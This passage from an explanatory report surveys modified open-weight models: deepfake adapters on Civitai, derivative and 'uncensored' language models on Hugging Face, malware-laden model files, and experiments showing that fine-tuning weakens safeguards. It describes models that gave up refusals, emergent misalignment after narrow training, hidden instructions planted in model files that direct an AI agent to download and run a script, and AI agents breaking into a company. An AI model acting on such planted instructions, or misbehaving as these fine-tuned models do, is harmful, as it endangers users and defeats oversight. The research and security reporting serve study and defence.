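The rest of the site was more varied. Nearly a third of the models had the tag "anime". The most downloaded adapter, with 594,000 downloads, steered pictures away from common flaws. Two others in the top thirty corrected badly drawn hands, and another imitated Chinese ink painting. But several of the thirty were pornographic, and one with 363,000 downloads had a name that referred to undressing people.

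The NSFW share of images rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024. The paper seems to count as NSFW any image that Civitai rated above PG, the mildest of its five levels, so the 80% probably includes swimwear as well as pornography. Wagner and Cetinic also note that automatic classifiers wrongly flag pictures of women more often than pictures of men. A constant bias couldn't explain why the share nearly doubled in two years, but a change in how Civitai rated images might explain part of the rise.

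In one study 80% of the images were NSFW, while in the other 84% of the models were neither sexual nor deepfakes. Both figures can be true because the first comes from rating pictures and the second mostly from reading file names, and a model with an innocent name can produce many explicit pictures. Wagner and Cetinic prompted the ten most popular complete models with the single word "woman", and then with "man". The women were mostly nude, while the men often wore professional clothes. The original Stable Diffusion models had the same bias, but less of it. This was a small demonstration with one random seed, but it suggests that somebody who downloads a popular model to draw portraits could get nudity without asking for it.

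The way people label training pictures may partly explain this. Most people don't want to write captions by hand, so they use captioning programs, many of which use tags from Danbooru, the anime image board. Wagner and Cetinic found at least one sexual tag in about half of the popular models whose captions they could recover. A maker may therefore add sexual associations to a model by accident.

All these counts cover only published files. Civitai reported that people trained 446,000 adapters with its tools in 2024, according to Kamachee and colleagues. That is twice the number of adapters on the site in January 2025, after more than two years of uploads. Many of the adapters missing from the site were presumably failed attempts, but others must have been kept private or uploaded elsewhere.

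### Civitai bans real people

Card payment processors began pressuring Civitai in spring 2025. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the site first stopped people from earning money from content about real people and made that content harder to find. On 22 May, Civitai's *Policy Update* (2025) announced the removal of all models and images of real people, including innocuous images and people who weren't famous. The ban even covered fan art of Indiana Jones, because the character has Harrison Ford's face. Civitai cited new laws in the United States and Europe, but described the change as a condition for continuing talks with payment companies. It also left open the possibility of allowing such models again if it could verify consent.

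404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would hamper the makers of non-consensual pornography "at least temporarily". 404 Media's later report *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* used Wagner and Cetinic's data to follow what happened. Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models, more than either study had counted, but users would have added about 12,000 in the five months before the ban if they had kept to the December 2024 rate.

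Before the models were deleted, volunteers organised on Discord to save them and re-uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face. This count, about a tenth of the deleted models, includes only those a journalist could trace. The new pages had generic titles such as "Test model". If Hawkins and colleagues had then repeated their count, which relied on names and descriptions, they would have missed nearly all of these models.

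Sources disagree on whether Hugging Face's rules allowed these files. Hawkins and colleagues read its content policy as prohibiting anything published without the explicit consent of the people it represents. 404 Media found a ban on sexual content made without consent, but nothing that explicitly prohibited models of real people. 404 Media cited a pair of Vladimir Putin adapters, which someone might want for satire, as an example of a defensible use. But most of the re-uploaded models imitated female celebrities. Kamachee and colleagues report that Hugging Face left some of these models online for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

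Kamachee and colleagues argue that bans are useful even though the files move elsewhere. They compare the problem to online piracy, where one study found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. They say obstacles matter even more for sexual deepfakes, because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. This seems right about casual users, but nobody has measured how many abusive images people made before and after Civitai's ban, so its effect on victims is unknown.

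Soon afterwards, Stability AI prohibited the use of its models for sexually explicit content, effective 31 July 2025. Civitai announced in its *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) that it would remove Stability AI's core models from the site's own image generator.

### Hugging Face in July 2026

*Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a report by AI Forensics, tested nine models on Hugging Face, which hosted more than 2.9 million at the time. Engadget covered the investigation in July 2026 in *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (Moon, 2026). The story's summary line reads as if researchers had found that most of the site's models would make non-consensual deepfakes, which is a much broader claim than the report makes.

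They chose the nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked as most relevant on 25 June. Spaces are small web apps on the site that let people run a model in a browser. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and one plain request to undress the person, without trying to get round any safeguards. Seven of the nine complied. The report doesn't name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test exactly or check whether the other two would have complied with different wording. The result is still worrying because these were prominent general tools and the request was blunt.

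The investigators also had a language model read the code of the most-liked Spaces in 14 categories. Only 3% checked the finished image or video for explicit content, and none checked the user's request or picture. This method covers only each Space's own code, so it wouldn't detect a safeguard inside the underlying model.

For the third part, the researchers published image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. In one week they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages, about 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or sexualise the person in the picture, nearly always a woman, and 6.7% (about 50 requests) concerned a minor.

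It is doubtful that the 73% is a lower bound for Spaces like these, although Bouchaud and Semenzin consider it one because they did not advertise theirs as sexual. They recorded nothing that would identify users, so a few persistent people could have sent many of the requests, rewording them each time the error appeared. Someone who only wanted to remove a background would probably have gone to another tool after the first failure. The requests are strong evidence that people try to use ordinary editing tools for abuse, but weaker evidence of how many do.

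Only 3.6% of the requests involved recognisable people, though the investigators couldn't tell how many of the people in the pictures were real and how many were AI-generated. The adapters on Civitai mostly imitated well-known people. An editing model needs only one photograph of a person, so it can put thousands of private people at risk without anyone making a derivative model. As editing models improve, the number of adapters will become a poorer measure of how many people are in danger.

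In France, the children's commissioner, Sarah El Haïry, referred the report to the European Commission, the police's online reporting service and the media regulator, according to Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*. An August update to the project's web page, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), describes a prototype that automatically tests whether Spaces can make such images. If it works at scale, Hugging Face could test what an app does instead of relying on its name.

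### Counting victims

Another approach is to start with a list of people and search for deepfakes of them. In *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) checked all 5,872 sitting members of the EU national parliaments examined and linked 138 women and nine men to deepfake pornography. That is one woman in 14 and about one man in 500. After adjusting for factors such as age and prominence, Shultz found women were 33 times as likely as men to be affected.

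A count like this measures the harm more directly than any count of models, because it includes images from any source, whether a public adapter, a private one or a hosted service. However, it can't show which of these tools people used, and politicians are far more exposed than most people. The total also includes members who appeared only on what Shultz calls gateways, pages that put ordinary photographs of a politician beside a link to an undressing app. Some of the 147 may not have had a fake image made of them yet.

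## Counts of modified language models

Latitude fine-tuned GPT-2 for AI Dungeon as early as 2019, but changing language models only became a popular hobby in 2023. That February, Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, a much stronger model than GPT-2, to researchers who applied for them. About a week later someone posted the weights on 4chan, and within weeks hobbyists had compressed the model to run on laptops and were fine-tuning it to follow instructions.

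Most published derivatives are hosted on Hugging Face, which gives every model its own page. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) reports more than 300,000 of these pages in August 2023, and *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) reports 555,755 in March 2024. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports 3,273,389 in November 2026. These totals include original models as well as derivatives, so they show how fast the site has grown but not how many of its models are derivatives.

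### Family trees

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They used the "base model" label, in which uploaders name the model they started from and state whether they fine-tuned it, merged it, repackaged it or made an adapter for it. Following these labels from each model to its base leads back to an original model.

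One family tree of models starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives. Eighteen come directly from IBM's model: five fine-tuned versions and 13 repackaged copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have derivatives of their own, so the other 128 derivatives descend from those two. A fault introduced in either could have spread to many later models without being in IBM's original.

Nobody has an exact total for derivatives. Laufer and colleagues compared licences in 320,065 pairs of parent and child models, which suggests that there were around 300,000 labelled derivatives by mid-2025, since a merged model has several parents and can appear in more than one pair. The true number must be higher, because some uploaders leave the label blank. A third of all the models had no model card, and most of those had no recorded relatives. Some of these may be original models, but outsiders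 have no easy way to tell.

For fine-tuning alone, the researchers found 191,072 pairs of parent and modified models. In 40,922 of them, or about 21%, the parent was itself a fine-tuned version of another model. An assessment of the original model is therefore often at least two steps removed from the model people are using, although the original developer often takes the first step by fine-tuning its own base model into a chat version.

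The researchers borrow ideas from genetics, treating the labels and text on models' pages as genes, and find that two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. This shows that people describe their derivatives in similar ways, perhaps because the same software fills in the labels. It provides little evidence about whether a derivative inherits its parent's faults, which someone would have to test by running the models.

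The labeled task also changes between parent and child in 23% of cases. This is not a rate of repurposing, because many older language models were meant to be adapted. A developer who trains a model to fill in missing words usually expects other people to turn it into something else, such as a program that sorts reviews. The figure also leaves out some repurposing, because a chat model fine-tuned to write scam emails still comes under "text generation", as the original did.

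### What people download

The family trees count an unused experiment the same as a model with millions of users. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, instead measured downloads, using Hugging Face's internal records from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download of a model per user per day, to reduce the effect of automated programs, and dropped models with fewer than 200 downloads. The cutoff removed more than a million of the 1.88 million models but only 2.4% of the downloads.

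The researchers paid people to trace the descent of the 2,875 models that had been among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week. These accounted for about half of all downloads. A caption in the paper says that 7% of downloads went to models that had gone through two or more rounds of modification. It also gives separate shares for three kinds of second-round change, which add up to 16%, so the 7% figure may be too low or may mean something slightly different. The sample covers all kinds of models, not just language models. It includes only popular ones, so it can't show how often people use obscure derivatives.

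Three accounts that mainly convert other people's models into more convenient formats received over 22% of downloads of recent models in the year to August 2025. Among popular models, the share of downloads going to compressed versions rose from 1.1% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025. Many people therefore get a model from someone other than its developer, even when they want it unchanged.

Lambert and Brand (2026) cover only language models in *The ATOM Report*. They track about 1,500 well-known models and count a derivative if its label names one of them as the parent and it has more than five downloads. They exclude repackaged copies, which would otherwise dominate the count for small, popular models. By this measure, Alibaba's Qwen family was the base for 1% of new derivatives in January 2024 and 69% in February 2026. The share based on Meta's Llama models peaked at 44% in August 2024, then fell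 to 11%.

These are shares of new derivatives, and the report gives no total. The method also seems to leave out most later generations, since a model based on a hobbyist's version of Qwen has a parent that isn't on the list. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that spam got through their filter, and they attribute an odd result in June 2024 to it. None of this probably explains a rise from 1% to 69%. Alibaba's choices about training and safeguards now affect more derivatives than any other developer's, but Qwen3 alone includes 66 models, and testing one Qwen model wouldn't cover the rest.

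### Licences and documentation down the line

Laufer and colleagues found that the derivative had a different licence from its parent model in 15% of pairs, or about 48,000 cases, and the changes were mostly from stricter to looser terms. Google's Gemma licence, for instance, prohibits some uses, including making pornography, and requires anyone who passes the model on to include the agreement. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which have no such conditions.

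The researchers measured the drift by arranging the 20 most common licences in the order that best fitted the changes, and found that 84% of the changes went from an earlier licence to a later one. An order chosen to fit the data will always fit fairly well, but random changes would have given a figure much closer to half. Most of the licences at the start of the order come from companies or restrict use, while those at the end are mostly permissive or only require people to share on the same terms.

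Some of these changes may break the original licence. The paper suggests that makers care more about openness than about the risk of legal action, but its data don't include the makers' own reasons, and carelessness would produce the same results. An uploader who picks a familiar licence from a menu may never have read the old one. Whatever the reason, someone who finds the third or fourth version of a model may see no prohibited uses on its page, even though the first developer listed several.

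Derivatives also have shorter model cards. On average, a parent's card is about twice as long as its child's, and about 30% of derivatives have a card with a phrase such as "automatically generated". Only the maker knows which examples they used, and an automatic card often can't supply that information. A short card might still be enough if the maker changed very little and linked to the original.

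Longpre and colleagues found a similar decline in information about training data. Models with disclosed and available data received 79.3% of downloads in 2022 but about 39% in 2025. Some of this fall could come from the growth of derivatives, because the annotators judged a derivative only by the data its maker had added. If someone fine-tuned a well-documented model and didn't describe the new examples, the fine-tuned model counted as undisclosed.

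Derivatives also tend to list fewer languages than their parent models, with a shift toward English. A derivative may still work in the languages it no longer lists, but a maker who tests it only in English won't know whether it has become worse, or less safe, in Vietnamese, for example.

### Models without safeguards

Some people modify a language model so that it stops refusing requests, and they usually advertise the result as "uncensored". *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, counts such models on Hugging Face from January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 keywords, some in Chinese and Japanese, and went through everything published by 15 makers it already knew about. It then used GPT-5 to filter the 17,727 candidate pages, which removed 30% and left 12,360.

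| What the page holds | Pages |
|---|---|
| Original model with safeguards removed | 3,471 |
| Repackaged copy | 8,164 |
| Merged model | 547 |
| Dataset for removing safeguards | 178 |

These models made up about 0.4% of the 2.9 million models that Hugging Face hosted in mid-2026, but their number is growing quickly. Makers published about 89 originals a month until November 2025, when new software made the work much easier, and about 338 a month after that.

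At least 1,055 accounts produced originals, and 61% of them published only one. Other people do most of the repackaging. At least 1,011 accounts repackaged models, but only 24% of the accounts that produced originals did so. Three accounts made 52% of the copies. The largest takes requests from the public. The third-largest belongs to a student who had converted more than 26,000 models of all sorts, only 364 of which were on 10a Labs' list. That student, at least, seems to produce models without safeguards as a by-product of converting nearly everything.

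There were about 2.4 copies for each original on average, but the number varied a lot. One producer's 192 originals led to roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each. For everyone else, the average was just under two.

People who remove safeguards seem to choose whichever base models are popular. Chinese models were the base for 1% of these pages in early 2024 and about half by early 2026. Lambert and Brand found a higher Chinese share, 70%, among new derivatives in general. The comparison is rough because the two studies treat repackaged copies differently, but it gives no reason to think people who remove safeguards especially prefer Chinese models.

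### Why deleting the original leaves the copies

A repackaged copy is a complete model with its own weights, so it still works if the original is removed from Hugging Face, though its "base model" label may then point to a missing page. The copy is in somebody else's account, sometimes on another site, where the maker of the original can't delete it.

10a Labs concludes that removing originals does little to reduce supply. The reasoning is sound, but the company didn't measure how many copies survive when an original disappears. Its one example is the second-largest repackager, whose account and 936 copies disappeared from Hugging Face after the data collection. The company says copies made from that account's files persist elsewhere, but not how many.

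The same example also supports a more hopeful view, because more than a tenth of all the repackaged copies disappeared from the site along with one account. If three accounts make half the copies, a site that wanted to limit the supply could start with those three instead of pursuing a thousand producers. But others might take over the work, and users who rely on those accounts for ordinary models would lose that source.

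### How far to trust the count

Like the counts of image models, this count misses private copies and files with vague names. It also misses models whose makers weakened the safeguards unintentionally, and it can include models that don't behave as their names suggest. 10a Labs cites an earlier survey by Sokhansanj in which supposedly uncensored models complied with only 74.1% of unsafe requests.

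GPT-5 sorted each page once, and nobody checked a sample by hand. It may have made few mistakes, but the report gives no error rate. The totals also count pages, so one set of weights in three formats can be counted three times. This matters more for estimating how many different models there are to test than for judging how easy the models are to find.

Other counts give quite different numbers. Sokhansanj found 8,608 such models in 2025, and Lin and colleagues identified about 11,000 that year. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026, based on three labels that makers use. That is barely half of what 10a Labs had found by March, and the most likely explanation is that many pages have none of these labels. All four counts show that there are thousands of these models, but it would be unwise to rely on them for a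 much more precise estimate.

### What people build with them

Model counts measure supply, so 10a Labs also searched GitHub for applications. It found 1,643 that used an uncensored model, recommended one or had one as the default. The most common were general chatbots (37%), followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs (16% each). The company classed 411 applications (25%) as explicitly malicious and the other 1,232 (75%) as ambiguous, meaning they could serve good or bad purposes.

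There was no class for harmless applications. A program that uses an uncensored model to summarise a lawyer's case files, perhaps because ordinary models refuse to process descriptions of violence, would have to be classed as "ambiguous". The malicious class covers tools for hacking and fraud, but also anything whose content specifically exploits the lack of safeguards, which could include a program for writing erotic stories about adults. The 25% therefore doesn't measure how many applications are for crime.

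Published code is also weak evidence of use. The 1,643 applications had about 11,600 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks), an average of seven each, and many may never have had a user besides their author. The GitHub count could therefore easily be too high as a measure of active projects. It could also easily be too low as a measure of serious abuse, because a criminal with a working tool has little reason to publish it.

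New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025, and the increase began before the jump in new originals. It coincided with the growth of Ollama, a popular program with its own library of models that people can install with one command, and 43% of the applications mention Ollama. This is only a correlation, but programmers plausibly care more about how easy a model is to install than about how many alternatives exist.

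### Should a repository host them?

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt computer systems, break into them or write malicious code. The policy is less clear about models that simply don't refuse requests. In early October 2026 the site took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose maker had advertised it for cyberattacks. When Stokel-Walker looked in November, the same maker still had other unrestricted models there, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models advertised for attacks were also still up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed only that version.

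Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but that giving everyone a model with the safeguards already removed is different. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, called such models "certainly problematic". The developer of a tool for removing safeguards replied that removal merely "turns a model into an answering machine" and doesn't make it a weapon. Andrew Arditi, whose research on why models refuse requests helped make the removal possible, said he felt "a bit torn".

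Arditi's position shows why this is hard to settle. Researchers who want to understand how refusal works, or how easily it fails, have to study models that don't refuse. People who test filters for harmful text need a source of such text. Researchers could share these models privately, but then students and independent researchers without the right contacts would find it harder to check their results.

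Security work provides the most practical argument. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Staff first tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but this failed. Such an analysis involves giving the model large amounts of real attack material, and Boudier advises other companies to have an open-weight model ready on their own machines. The piece appears on Hugging Face's blog, and the company benefits if people take the advice, but the episode is still a real example of hosted models not working for a defender. However, it supports open-weight models in general, and a company could follow the advice with a model whose safeguards are intact.

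In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an analysis by Anthropic, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude that the model's weak safeguards significantly help attackers and that its abilities can also help defenders. It is harder to say how much hosting a modified version helps either side. As with deepfake adapters, it probably helps people with little skill the most, since experts on both sides can make their own. A ready-made model helps both a beginner with bad intentions and a small charity that can't afford a security team.

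Woodward's objection seems strongest for models whose makers advertise them as tools for attack. Removing these models would have very little effect on legitimate users, who can usually do the same work with a model advertised differently. But removal may not achieve much, because a maker can keep the file and change the description, as uploaders did with the models that Civitai banned. People could also easily get round a requirement to identify themselves before downloading, as they did with Llama 3.

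### Malware in five models

People who download these models can also be attacked through them. On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, a security researcher, scanned every public model page on Hugging Face, more than 3.27 million, and found five that contained an attack. Two carried a program that lets an attacker control a Windows computer remotely. The other three contained hidden instructions meant to make an AI agent download and run a script. At least four of the five had names advertising that the model was uncensored or had no safeguards.

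The five models had 2,428 downloads. The headline of Düzgün's article calls these "victims", but the text explains that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people, so the number of people affected is probably lower. The attack may also have failed on some users' computers.

Five cases in 3.27 million is a tiny proportion, but it is a minimum, because a scan can find only the kinds of attack it looks for. Uncensored models make up well under 1% of the site but most of the cases. This does not show that they are especially dangerous to download, because only two uploaders were behind all five cases, and the pattern reflects their choice of bait. Uncensored models make sense as bait because someone who wants a model that the original developer would never publish has to get it from a stranger, and may be used to ignoring warnings.

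One of the uploaders altered the files some days after publishing them, so a single check at upload would have missed part of the attack. Hugging Face had disabled all five pages by 29 November. That day, KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) reported that one of the models was still available from Ollama, with 173 downloads. The German site had found that the file's digital fingerprint matched the one in Düzgün's analysis.

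## Experiments on safeguards lost by accident in fine-tuning

People who publish "uncensored" models remove safeguards on purpose, but a shop that fine-tunes a chat model on its customer emails could weaken the model's safeguards without noticing. To find this kind of damage, researchers test a model with harmful requests, fine-tune it on harmless examples, and test it again.

### The same requests before and after

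In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models on Alpaca and Dolly, which are popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. One was GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI fine-tuned for customers, and the other was Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The researchers also fine-tuned the Llama model on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of instructions about pictures.

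The test had 330 harmful requests, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that the two companies' policies prohibit. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5, and the table gives the share that scored 5, the most harmful.

| Model | Training examples | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
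| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of very harmful answers rose from about 18 to 105. The model, the requests and the scoring stayed the same, so the training must have caused the rise. The training made only one pass through the examples, and for Llama the researchers used Meta's recommended settings. Changing the weights in bigger steps generally made the damage worse. The damage also varied by topic, and the safeguards were consistently among the weakest on requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning.

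Both models are now very old, but researchers have repeated the experiment on newer ones. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) tested a Llama model with 1 billion weights and a Mistral model with 7 billion. They trained each model five times on Alpaca and five times on Dolly, changing only the random seed, which controls the chance elements of training. After training on either dataset, both models complied with more of the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a standard test. The size of the increase depended partly on the seed. After four passes through Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. If a study trains each model only once, a difference of a few points may therefore be due to chance.

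A later study by some of the same researchers found much less damage. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, point out that people usually fine-tune a model to get better at something and keep the version that does it best. They therefore fine-tuned four models of 1 to 8 billion weights on tasks with checkable answers, such as school mathematics.

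Safety generally fell during the first two passes through the examples and then recovered. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. Qwen-3-4B, which started with harmful answers to 27% of requests, often ended up safer, and its most accurate mathematics version gave harmful answers to only 8.5%. Only the smallest model was worse on average. Vishnubhotla and colleagues don't know why safety recovers. Their results don't contradict the earlier ones, but they show that the effect of harmless fine-tuning depends on the model, the examples and when the user stops training.

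### A narrow task with broad effects

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can also change how a model answers unrelated questions. Fraser and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it became misaligned on many questions that had nothing to do with code. This is called emergent misalignment, which *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) defines as coherent, broad misbehaviour that results from narrow fine-tuning. The paper lists risky financial advice as another kind of training data that produces it. A company could cause emergent misalignment by accident if it trained a model on its own old code without realising that the code was full of security holes.

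Later experiments have produced very different rates. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three models, one trained on medical data, one on finance and one on sports. Each answered 168 questions outside their subjects eight times. The medical model gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time, the finance model 34.5% and the sports model 27.3%. The study also measured how likely each model and its base were to give a fixed bad answer instead of a good one. In the validation set, fine-tuning made the bad answer relatively more likely in nine of ten pairs for every model. Chance differences in what a model writes don't affect this measure, but the medical model had written the answers, so they may suit that model best.

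The training examples may not need to be harmful. *Position* (2026), which argues that research on misalignment needs stronger evidence, describes models trained on unusual but harmless preferences, one set aesthetic and the other scatological. Each model answered eight open-ended questions 150 times. GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence, which excluded incoherent answers.

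After the aesthetic training, 54 of 918 coherent answers (5.9%) were misaligned, as were 47 of 1,039 (4.5%) after the scatological training. The paper compares these rates with the 4.0% found in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. The rates are similar, but the test used only eight questions, and a judge could give a crude joke a low alignment score without the model having become malicious more broadly.

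The effect also varies from question to question. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. So some of the variation comes from the original model. They also tried different training schedules, but found no strong example of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned elsewhere.

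### Tests of published derivatives

Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, examined models that other people had fine-tuned and published, whereas in a laboratory the researcher chooses the examples and settings. They collected 2,688 derivatives of four models with 1 to 2 billion weights, 3,353 derivatives of Llama-3.1-8B, and 132 of Qwen3.5-27B.

The researchers tested 19 of the 2,688 derivatives: 11 small ones, four with 8 billion weights and four with 27 billion. Keyword filters first reduced the 2,688 to 1,298, and a language model then checked whether each model card documented the task, the method, the training data and anything about safety. Only 147 cards mentioned safety. The researchers then chose a varied selection by hand. The makers of at least six of the tested models had tried to reduce refusals or used training data labelled harmful, so the 19 aren't a random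 sample of models made by well-meaning users.

For safety, the researchers used five sets of harmful requests, and three language models voted on whether each answer complied. The score for each set was

S = 100 × (1 − share of harmful requests that succeeded)

and the safety score was the average of the five. The loss is the parent's score minus the derivative's. By this measure, 12 of the 19 derivatives were less safe than their parents and seven were safer. The changes ranged from 14.2 points worse to 18.5 points better, with an average of 1.2 points worse. Without the six deliberate cases, eight of 13 were less safe. The paper gives a larger average loss of 4.9 points for the Llama-3.2-1B group, but this includes Meta's raw model from before its chat training, which isn't a derivative of the chat model. Without it, the average loss is 3.1 points.

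All four derivatives made for programming were less safe, by about 3 to 13 points, though their makers probably did not intend to change how the model handles harmful requests. Safety fell most in a model trained on a content safety dataset. When asked for the birthday of the cartoon character Pikachu, it replied with a question about the next full moon, so the training may have damaged the model generally. Safety improved most in a model trained to operate other software, but that model also became much more likely to refuse harmless requests.

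These scores are rough. In the main check of the judges, all three agreed on only 22.4% of answers, while three judges choosing between the two labels at random would agree 25% of the time. One derivative scored 3.8 points safer than its parent even though its maker had removed its refusals. The majority vote probably corrects some errors, but small differences between models mean little. The large losses are more believable, and they show that a parent's score isn't a safe substitute for testing the derivative.

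Researchers have studied medical models particularly closely. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical requests about matters such as poisoning and overdoses. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave unsafe answers to 1.6% of them. One medical derivative of that model, UltraMedical, gave unsafe answers to 61.2%, but another did so for only 4.8%. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), which uses conversations in Japanese, two medical models also scored lower for safety than their Qwen3 parents, at 4.50 and 4.85 compared with 5.60 and 6.40.

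But *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found that UltraMedical was consistently safer than its parent, while three other medical families were less safe. The two studies used different requests and may have used different versions of UltraMedical, so each result could be right for its own setting. A hospital would have to test the model on the requests it expected to receive.

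Comparing a published derivative with its parent also can't show which part of the process weakened the safeguards, because the maker may have changed the examples, training method and answer format all at once. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) makes this point about OLMo 3, a family of models available at several stages of training. Safety differed between stages, but the branches also had different training data and objectives, so the result couldn't be attributed to training in reasoning alone.

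### When a worse score means more danger

A higher rate of "harmful" answers sometimes means only that a model has stopped making sense. Vishnubhotla and colleagues trained Qwen-3-4B on multiple-choice science questions, and the share of its answers rated harmful rose from 27.0% to 48.7% in the most accurate version. They found that many answers from models trained this way were a single letter, even when the request was for something dangerous. The automatic judge had marked many of these letters as unsafe, although they gave no dangerous information.

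The choice of test can also reverse the result. After mathematics training, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than before on SORRY-Bench but less safe on another set of harmful requests.

A model can also comply with a harmful request without giving useful help. Fraser and colleagues found that two fine-tuned models both complied with a request for hate speech, and both replies counted equally as failures, although one was essentially harmless and the other highly toxic. Li, Sun and colleagues deal with this by separately counting answers that contain concrete instructions for doing harm. UltraMedical gave such instructions in response to 47.5% of the requests, so most of its unsafe answers included them. This is better evidence of danger than the 61.2% alone, although the instructions may be wrong.

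Harm also depends on who uses the model and what they ask. A derivative that sorts a firm's invoices may never receive a dangerous request, while one that tutors teenagers probably will. Qi and colleagues use a school chatbot as an example because its maker might trust the original safeguards and not recheck them. The experiments use requests written for tests, so they can't show how often real users would make such requests or act on the answers. To find out whether the scores predict harm, researchers would have to follow several derivatives in use and see whether those with worse scores caused more incidents.

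### Why safeguards weaken

Qi and colleagues suggested two explanations for the loss of safeguards. A model might forget its safety training as it learns new material, or training it to be helpful might conflict with training it to refuse. Fraser and colleagues tested whether the new material matters or whether any further training would do the same damage. They had Llama-3.2-1B write its own answers to the questions in Alpaca and Dolly, then used the same method to train it on those answers, which contained nothing new to the model. Safety fell much less than with the original answers, and one version became safer for a while.

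The content or format of the examples seems to matter most. Fraser and colleagues cite earlier work which found that examples with lists, bullet points and mathematical formats weaken safeguards most. A filter that looks for harmful content would let all of these through. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) cites several studies in which as few as 100 harmless examples severely weakened a model's safeguards.

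Another explanation is that the safeguards are shallow. Safety training often has most of its effect on the first few words of an answer, making it begin with something like "I can't help". A little training on answers that begin helpfully could then undo much of this effect. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) proposes a way of fine-tuning that limits changes to these opening words, and reports that protecting them makes a model harder to turn away from safe behaviour.

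Safety training can affect more than the opening words of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how strongly training discouraged unsafe text at each position in an answer. Its method, which trains a model in stages, raised the average effect between positions 20 and 100 from 3.3 to 9.0. This made the models better at resisting attacks that get past the opening words, but it doesn't show that the safeguards would survive later fine-tuning.

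*AsFT* (2025) explains the loss of safeguards by how fine-tuning moves the model's weights. It describes a narrow "safety basin", a range of weights within which a model stays safe. Moving along the basin does little damage, but a small move sideways can take the model out of it. Harmful answers became less common when the researchers limited how far fine-tuning could move the weights sideways, but stayed common when they limited movement along the basin instead. This is good evidence that the direction of the change matters, not only its size.

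Measuring a model's internal pattern for refusal has so far not been a reliable substitute for testing it with harmful requests, so an assessor still has to run the model. Han and Takahashi measured how far each derivative had moved from its parent's refusal pattern. This distance was only weakly linked to the overall decline, which also covered general ability and needless refusals. Some models had hardly moved by this measure and still got much worse. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the refusal pattern isn't the same thing as the basin.

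### Ways to keep the safeguards

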